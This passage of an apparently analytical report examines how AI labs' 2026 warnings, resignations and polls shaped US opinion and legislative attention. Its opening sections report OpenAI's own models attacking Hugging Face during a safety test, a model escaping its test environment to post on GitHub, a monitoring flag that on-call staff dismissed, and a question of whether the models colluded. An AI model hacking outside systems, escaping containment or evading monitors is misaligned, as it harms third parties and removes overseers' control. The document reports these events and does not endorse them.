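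The meaning of the incident changed on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the attackers and called the event "unprecedented". The danger now came from a leading lab that had lost control of its own product during a safety test. This gave the incident a much higher signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' terms, because it suggested that the people managing the risk were not in control of it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before this announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

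OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By OpenAI's later account, the delay came from late detection rather than concealment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence against its own models only on July 20 and went public the next day. If that account is right, OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but its monitoring had missed an attack by its own models for about a week.

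The first announcement left many questions open. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details" and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked the company to publish a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

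OpenAI's August report answered some of these questions and revealed new failures. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report left out both the researchers' instructions to the models and the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at the conference. Redwood and METR, a group that tests AI models, wrote the outside analysis at OpenAI's request, and it covered only July 7 to 13.

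OpenAI released the facts in stages, which gave journalists several occasions to return to the story. This may not have been intentional, since a proper investigation takes time, but a single complete report in July might have produced less coverage overall. The incident also affected other labs, as the Swiss recall affected French cheesemakers. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

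The technology press covered the incident heavily, but most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of several leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on July 28, the day of publication. Within days there were 1,324, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026). On July 29, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

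A joint letter makes speaking out less socially risky. An employee who calls alone for slower development may seem disloyal, but one of 1,134 signatories is much less likely to, particularly when the chief executive has also signed. This also makes each signature weaker evidence of strong conviction than a resignation. Some people may have signed because signing had become normal in their team.

### September 2026

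In a September 6 blog post, Pachocki wrote that a race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky and that he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Two days later, Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

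Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On September 9, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and warned that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

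Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared on September 12, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* opened with his prediction about rogue AI agents taking over the internet. The Associated Press reported that Altman also called for regulation and independent testing that month.

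Amodei passed on Coxon's description of the danger but replaced the remedy. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. This fits Kasperson and colleagues' description of a station, although Amodei may well have planned the essay before Coxon resigned.

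Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views before Amodei's essay appeared, so a poll taken later that month could not isolate the essay's effect.

### Three resignations compared

The table compares Coxon's post with those of Sharma and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The view counts and the description of public attitudes to data centres come from Lichtenberg.

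| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 100 million within days |
| Breach by a lab's own models in the preceding months | none comparable | none comparable | Hugging Face |
| Opposition to data centres | barely tracked | turning into a majority | clear majority |
| Colleagues' endorsement | little reported | little reported | several senior researchers |

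By September 13, paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post, about 28 times as many as Leike's. These figures are rough because they cover different lengths of time, and a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, possibly more than once for the same person.

Judging by the number of reposts, Coxon's readers don't seem to have been unusually keen to share the post. Lichtenberg reports about 5,000 reposts of Sharma's announcement, or one for every 200 views. By paddo's count, Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts, or about one for every 1,000 views. The lower rate is unsurprising, because a post usually loses some of its appeal when it reaches people who don't follow the subject closely. But it counts against the idea that Coxon's post spread further simply because its message was more compelling.

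The wording may still have mattered. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but Leike criticised a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A warning of death within a few years should cause more dread than a complaint about safety culture. Sharma's reference to "peril" was vaguer than either statement.

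### What made Coxon's post different?

The Hugging Face incident is a plausible reason Coxon's warning spread, because it made the danger concrete before Coxon spoke. Sharma and Leike had no comparable event to cite. However, Engagious's focus groups were unaware of the incident, which suggests that few ordinary readers had it in mind. It may have helped mainly by making people inside the labs more willing to speak, and their statements may then have reached a public that had missed the incident. Nolan writes that the recent hacks had alarmed many researchers, and Marks cited them when he backed Coxon.

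Hostility to data centres might have made people more receptive to warnings, but it can't explain why Coxon's post spread when others that summer did not. Someone already angry with AI companies has a reason to share an insider's accusation against them, but this anger built up gradually. Lichtenberg notes that opposition became a majority view only in early 2026, after months of complaints about electricity bills, and that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. The anger also has little to do with extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, attracted lasting attention when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, before data centres were a political issue.

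Axios and paddo put the most emphasis on support from colleagues. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. An outsider could dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or mistaken, but a senior researcher who agrees and still works at the company is harder to dismiss. Coxon had also claimed that executives sounded sensible in public and expressed fear in private. If that is true, Hubinger's statement may have encouraged others to reveal what they already thought, the kind of cascade Kuran and Sunstein describe.

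This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Paddo contrasts the support for Coxon with silence after earlier resignations, but Altman publicly agreed with Leike in 2024 that OpenAI had more to do, so agreement from within the company was not new. Still, a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is far more startling than a chief executive's general promise to improve. Second, it is unclear whether the support came before the post spread. Colleagues are more likely to comment on a post that is already spreading, so its reach may have caused some of their support.

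Coxon's personal sacrifice probably contributed less to the initial spread. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which should make him more credible, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. The post already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published the interview in which he explained this, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

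Chance is the hardest explanation to assess. Kuran and Sunstein observe that minor events can make a huge difference and may be impossible to identify afterwards. A popular account might have shared Coxon's post at a busy hour, or X's algorithm might have shown it to an unusually responsive group of users. Not all of the early attention was accidental, though. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Such preparation is common when people use their departure to make a public statement, and many well-prepared announcements still get little attention.

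### Too few cases, too many causes

Researchers can't separate these explanations using only these three posts, because nearly every factor that might have helped Coxon's warning spread was present in September 2026 and absent or weaker before. They would need cases where only some of those factors were present, such as a resignation that came soon after a serious incident but had no support from colleagues, or one that had many supporters but came in a quiet year. Lichtenberg's longer list of warnings includes Hinton's and Sutskever's departures and the employees' letter, but these took different forms and have no comparable view counts.

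The causes may also have multiplied one another's effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a recent incident, public anger and colleagues' support each triple a post's reach. Together they would multiply it by 27, close to the gap between Coxon and Leike. Removing any one of them would then cut the reach by two-thirds, so observers could correctly attribute most of the audience to any of the three.

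The way people choose cases is also a problem. Journalists compare Coxon with Leike and Sharma because those resignations attracted some attention. The comparison omits employees who resigned with warnings that almost nobody read, some of whom may also have had supportive colleagues or good timing. Without these cases, it is easy to mistake a common feature of resignations for the reason a warning spread.

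X's records could show whether Coxon's post spread widely before or after Hubinger replied to it. If views rose sharply just after the reply, particularly among people who had seen it, the case that colleagues' support helps warnings spread would be much stronger. If the post already had tens of millions of views by then, the reply did not start its spread.

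## Has public opinion followed the warnings?

To detect whether a warning changed public opinion, pollsters have to ask similar groups of people the same question before and after it, because even a post that appears on 100 million screens may change few minds. In the United States, five organisations have repeated a question about AI often enough to show a trend, but each asks about something different.

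### Five questions over time

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the only one of the five trends based on a question that doesn't mention AI. The group asks participants to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but someone who lists "technology" does not.

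The other four questions name AI. YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asked in a March 2026 telephone survey whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) compares the answers with those from April 2025.

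| Source | Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | – | 7% (Dec) | 12% (Apr) | 15% (Apr) | 24% (Dec) | 34% (Aug) |
| YouGov (2025) and its 2023 poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46% (Apr) | – | 37% (Mar), 43% (June) | – |
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
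| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar), 53% (Sept) |

Among the measures with several years of readings, only unprompted awareness rose every time. Pew's measure jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell nine points between April 2023 and March 2025, and the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. Both have since risen most of the way back. AI labs kept issuing warnings throughout this period, so repeated warnings evidently don't guarantee rising concern.

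The alarm of early 2023 may have faded. When YouGov first asked its question, ChatGPT had been out for four months, and more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. Two years later, many Americans had used a chatbot without any obvious disaster.

In YouGov's polling, concern had risen among liberals but not among conservatives by September 2026, so conservatives contributed little to any national increase since 2023.

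### What a prompt adds

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 12% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants listed AI as a likely cause of extinction. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference between the questions, since someone who has never thought about AI and extinction can still tick "somewhat concerned" when a pollster raises the idea.

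YouGov's own results show how much prompting affects answers. Early in a second poll that April, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% of respondents were concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, even though anyone worried about that should also be worried about extinction in general. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

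The level of concern in a prompted poll therefore means little by itself, but a change in that level can still be informative if the question stays the same. Answers to YouGov's question also seem fairly robust to changes in the survey. In the first April poll, respondents had just read about "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question about the proposed pause. In the second, YouGov moved the pause question to the end and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, but the result was 46% both times.

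Between 2023 and early 2025, more people came to connect AI with extinction without prompting, but fewer said the possibility concerned them. A warning could produce both results if it made the idea familiar without making it frightening. However, the two organisations surveyed different groups of people, so their results may not be directly comparable.

### How precise is the rise to 34%?

The increase in unprompted awareness from 24% to 34% in eight months is the most striking recent change in the table, but each survey had only about 300 participants. With samples this small, chance alone can shift a result by several points. The standard error of the difference, which measures this chance variation, is

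√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 17 points. Awareness among people of this kind almost certainly rose, but the rise could have been modest or large. The same calculation for the increase from 12% to 15% between 2023 and 2024 gives an interval that includes zero. The full rise from 7% to 34% is much more certain, with an interval of 21 to 33 points.

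The Existential Risk Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster than before. It rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.9, so the apparent acceleration could be due to chance.

These intervals also assume that the participants are a random sample of Americans, but they came from Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for paid research. Such people probably spend more time online than average and may hear more about AI. If that bias stayed constant, it would distort the level of awareness more than the trend. But their exposure to AI may also have grown faster than other Americans' since 2022, for example through the studies they take part in, and that would exaggerate the trend. The Existential Risk Observatory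 itself doubts that the 34% is very meaningful on its own, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously.

### Before and after September 2026

Several polls taken soon after the warnings of September 2026 produced alarming headlines. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that most respondents to a Politico poll believed AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. The two articles appeared two days apart and may describe the same poll. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

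Later that month, 73% of respondents to a second Quinnipiac University Poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC survey of September 24–28, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

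All these figures describe opinion after the warnings. They can't show what the warnings changed without an earlier answer to the same question, and comparing answers to different questions can create a false trend. In June, 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, and in September, 73% in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about human survival. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that alarm rose, because a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac's own polls could equally suggest that alarm fell, because 80% said in March that they were concerned about AI. But the March question covered everything about AI, from jobs to deepfakes, while the September question covered only human survival.

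Quinnipiac repeated its question on harm and good in September. That month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55% in March, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. The September poll surveyed 1,202 adults from the 24th to the 27th, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), so respondents had had about two weeks to hear the warnings. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was about 3.6 points, the margin for the change between the polls is roughly five points. The true change in the share expecting more harm was therefore probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

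This is the best before-and-after evidence on the September warnings. It rules out a large shift in how Americans expected AI to affect their own lives, but not a shift in their views on extinction. Someone who began to fear a catastrophe after reading Amodei's essay could still expect chatbots to be useful to them.

YouGov's polls suggest that concern about AI's risks was growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans surveyed on September 18–21 called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings about AI, also suggests growing concern. However, the rise could have begun well before September, given the events of that summer.

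The public also seems to worry more about a different danger from the one executives stressed. Amodei had warned of AI agents taking over the internet, but 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. That 33% might have been lower before the warnings.

### Concern without priority

The size of the gap between concern and salience depends on how pollsters measure salience. When Jain's poll let voters choose only two issues, 6% chose AI. An AP-NORC survey of October 8–12 let adults name many issues as among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI. That was still far below the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%), as EconoTimes reported.

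Gallup has voters rate each issue separately as extremely, very, moderately or not that important to their vote for Congress, so they can give any number of issues the top rating. In the October 2026 survey behind Saad's ranking, 30% rated the construction of data centres extremely important, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Concern about data centres is a poor measure of concern about AI risk, because a voter may oppose a data centre only to keep electricity bills down.

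Other polls that autumn also put living costs far ahead. In a Pew survey, the economy was very important to 84% of registered voters (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). About eight in ten voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). When asked an open-ended question about what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% of voters named an economic issue (Pew Research Center, 2026, *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center*).

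In Jain's figures, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% of all voters both thought this and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to make voters hardly more likely to prioritize AI. If so, a warning that convinced another 10% of voters that extinction was likely might barely change how they vote.

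Jain argued that AI's dangers remain theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compared AI with abortion, saying that ending *Roe v. Wade* was already unpopular but that polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His poll offers some evidence that exposure matters. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. But AI's effects on most people have so far been gradual, unlike a court ruling that ends a legal right in a day, so AI could remain a low priority for voters for years, or until a crisis.

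Senior congressional staff had a similar view of voters' priorities in April. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

### Jobs

Fear of job losses is the best-supported rival explanation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup found a similar pattern in 2026, when the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% and the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

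Pew's results by age make the connection more convincing. Its overall measure of concern barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but concern rose a lot in some age groups and fell a lot in others. The table shows each group's change in percentage points, calculated from McClain and Park's figures.

| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
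| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its general concern about AI grew. With only four groups, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance about one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. Young adults also differ from older ones in ways that could raise both measures, such as time spent on social media. But labs' warnings about extinction would not easily explain why concern rose by 16 points among people under 30 and fell by nine among those aged 50 to 64, unless the two groups heard very different warnings or reacted to them in opposite ways.

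Worry about jobs is a weaker explanation for concern about extinction. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, according to YouGov. The share worried about losing their own job or hours had stayed at about 35% since 2023. Yet concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. That increase is barely larger than sampling error would explain, but a new fear of unemployment probably didn't cause it.

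People don't always separate the fear of losing their jobs to AI from the fear of AI killing everyone. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will replace him. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". If Theusch told a pollster he was very concerned about AI, nobody could tell how much of his concern came from self-driving trucks, films or Dario Amodei's warnings.

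### Using the products

More Americans were using AI as their views of it became more negative. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. But regular users are less negative than others, the opposite of what one would expect if using AI made people dislike it. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans.

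Concern about extinction is an exception. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Some users may have concluded from experience that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Age could also explain the difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over, and younger adults probably used AI more. AI use might therefore help explain concern about extinction, but not the recent fall in AI's general reputation.

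### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres grew too late to explain most of the changes in opinion about AI. It became a majority view only in early 2026, after the jump in Pew's measure in 2023 and the rise in YouGov's in the spring of 2025. Opposition to building an AI data centre nearby also rose from 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 72% in September, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good stayed about the same.

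The reasons people give also have little to do with AI risk. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI itself wasn't an option, so some may have had that reason too.

### Incidents, coverage and the warnings themselves

The hacking incidents of July 2026 may help explain the latest rise in unprompted awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer", together with heavy media attention, may have caused it. But the previous survey was in December 2025, so awareness could have reached 34% before the first incident became public. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack alone is less likely to have caused the rise. Pew finished interviewing in June, so its survey can't show any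 effect of the July incidents.

Press coverage is harder to separate from the other explanations, because most people learn about incidents, layoffs and executives' statements from the news. It could still have an effect of its own if editors gave the same events more space. Testing this would require monthly story counts and polls frequent enough to show whether coverage or public concern rose first. When surveys are eight or twelve months apart, coverage could rise and fall several times between them.

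The warnings of September 2026 came too late to affect the 34%, but labs' earlier warnings remain a possible cause. The rise in Pew's measure between 2022 and 2023 coincided with both the open letter on a pause and the spread of ChatGPT. YouGov tested the letter's influence by randomly assigning its 1,000 respondents to different versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter and 61% when it said more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks". It was 60% when the question also included critics' objections.

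The four-point increase is well within sampling error for groups of about 330 people. Some respondents had probably already heard of the letter, so the test may understate its effect when it was news. But a majority supported a pause even when the question included no reason for one, which suggests that many Americans were uneasy enough about AI to support a pause without a reminder from AI leaders.

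### Has understanding improved?

There is much less evidence on public understanding of AI than on concern about it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. This measures confidence, and people who use a chatbot every day may feel they know it well without realising it can invent sources. Bryson Gillette's quiz tested actual knowledge of what AI can do, but a single survey can't show a trend.

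People's judgements of AI's performance have changed a little. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who told Gallup that AI is worse than people at giving medical advice fell by five percentage points, and the share who said it was worse at driving fell by seven. AI improved considerably over those years, so some people may have updated their views correctly, while others may have become too trusting. The answers alone don't show which changes were justified, especially for a task as broad as medical advice, where a chatbot might explain a common illness well but get a drug dose wrong.

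Many Americans know that AI's answers can be unreliable. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who used AI for research rose by 14 points, and by March one in five had used it for medical advice. General distrust is safer than blind trust, but it doesn't help users identify which answers to check.

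Americans are also more confident that they can spot AI output than their experience justifies. In the same poll, 56% were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, but 28% said they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. The true figure is probably higher, since some people never find out.

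## Do warnings reach legislators and change what they do?

Legislators can take up AI before voters consider it a priority. Few voters ask for rules on bank capital, for example, but governments write them anyway. A lab's warning could therefore change policy without first changing public opinion, if it persuades the small number of people who decide what a legislature discusses.

### How issues get onto the agenda

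In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in and around the US federal government to find out why officials take some subjects seriously and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly independent "streams". In the problem stream, a crisis, a statistic or a run of complaints convinces officials that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when somebody brings the three together during a brief "policy window".

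A lab's warning mostly affects the problem stream. It might convince a senator that AI is dangerous, but the senator still needs a workable bill and enough colleagues to pass it. Labs can also contribute to the policy stream by proposing rules, as Altman and Amodei have done.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy often stays the same for decades and then changes quickly. They argued that a small group of officials, specialists and companies usually controls a subject, and that a favourable public image protects the group's control. Such a group promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States with little opposition until the 1960s. Then some of its experts began to disagree in public, and critics found new audiences in other congressional committees, the courts and state governments. The industry was already in trouble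 before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If AI policy works the same way, a researcher's resignation in protest may unsettle it more than a warning from a chief executive who belongs to the group in control.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland found that disasters had less influence where no organised group was ready to use them.

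A warning does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because nothing has happened yet. The attack on Hugging Face fits better because it was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse was possible. But Birkland also expected officials and the public to learn of a focusing event at about the same time, whereas the facts of this attack came out over six weeks and much of the public missed them.

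### From news coverage to public discussion

Researchers struggle to measure the influence of news because editors choose stories that their readers already care about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, solved this by persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to cooperate. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiment. Two to five outlets at a time agreed to write about the same subject within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

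On the first day, Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, Americans wrote about 13,000 more posts than they otherwise would have, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or roughly 10% of a normal week's. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. By the sixth day the effect had faded to about zero.

This is strong evidence that coverage causes discussion, even coverage by about three small outlets. A leading newspaper may have much more influence. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality more than quadrupled on the day the *New York Times* ran an exclusive story about fracking and drinking water, although they did not control its timing.

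The experiment's conditions still differed greatly from those of a lab's warning. Its 11 policy areas did not include AI, and it excluded breaking news, which is how most people hear about a chief executive's statement. The outlets had also agreed in advance to publish, whereas a lab has to interest journalists first. Most importantly, the researchers counted posts by the public and didn't measure what legislators did. If discussion of a warning fades within a week, much of the pressure it creates could be gone before a committee can arrange a hearing.

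The evidence on whether public discussion then reaches officials is weaker. When Americans talk more about AI, federal policymakers tend to do so afterwards, but public discussion of AI's ethical implications doesn't seem to have drawn policymakers' attention to them. Even where the public speaks first, both groups could be reacting to the same news. At state level, *Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to compare what state lawmakers discussed with what local and national groups discussed. It suggests that state lawmakers are subject to several influences at once, so a national debate about AI has to compete with others for their time.

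### Writing to legislators directly

A lab can also approach legislators directly. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested that approach with a leading AI think tank, which emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office randomly received a story, expert information, or, in the control group, only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a technological competition issue or an ethical one. According to a summary of the study on the Living Library website, one story was about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

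The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link for more information, or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. The ethical and competitive versions also did equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices in the control group had engaged, the rates would have been 12.8% and 13.4%.

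It is encouraging for a lab that an unsolicited email on a technical subject can attract legislators' interest. But the sender was a think tank with no AI model to sell, and clicking a link takes little commitment and was possibly done by a legislator's assistant. Interest also doesn't guarantee support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A frightening account of an AI incident might similarly get a legislator's attention but leave them opposed to the accompanying bill.

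The effect may also have shrunk. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy, and state legislators have since introduced so many chatbot bills that emails about AI are less novel to them.

### 2023: attention without a federal law

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

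Stanford's AI Index counted 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, two senators who had questioned Altman, published a plan for an independent licensing body. The plan resembled Altman's proposal, making it one of the easier cases to trace of an executive's idea reaching legislators, but Congress never enacted it. In 2024, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards. Congress did little to follow up, according to the Associated Press story *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

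President Biden acted without Congress in October 2023, issuing an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, which illustrates how easily a government can undo a response that is not a statute.

In Britain the sequence of events is stronger evidence of the labs' influence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on May 24, 2023, and announced an international summit on AI safety two weeks later. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. However, in April, before the meeting, the government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models,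 so the labs did not introduce Sunak to the subject, though they may have influenced which risks the summit emphasised.

The effect of the warnings in 2023 is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which tens of millions of people had just started using. Legislators would have held hearings on ChatGPT even if every executive had called it safe. The warnings probably better explain why extinction was so prominent in those hearings than why the hearings took place.

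### A dangerous model and a real attack

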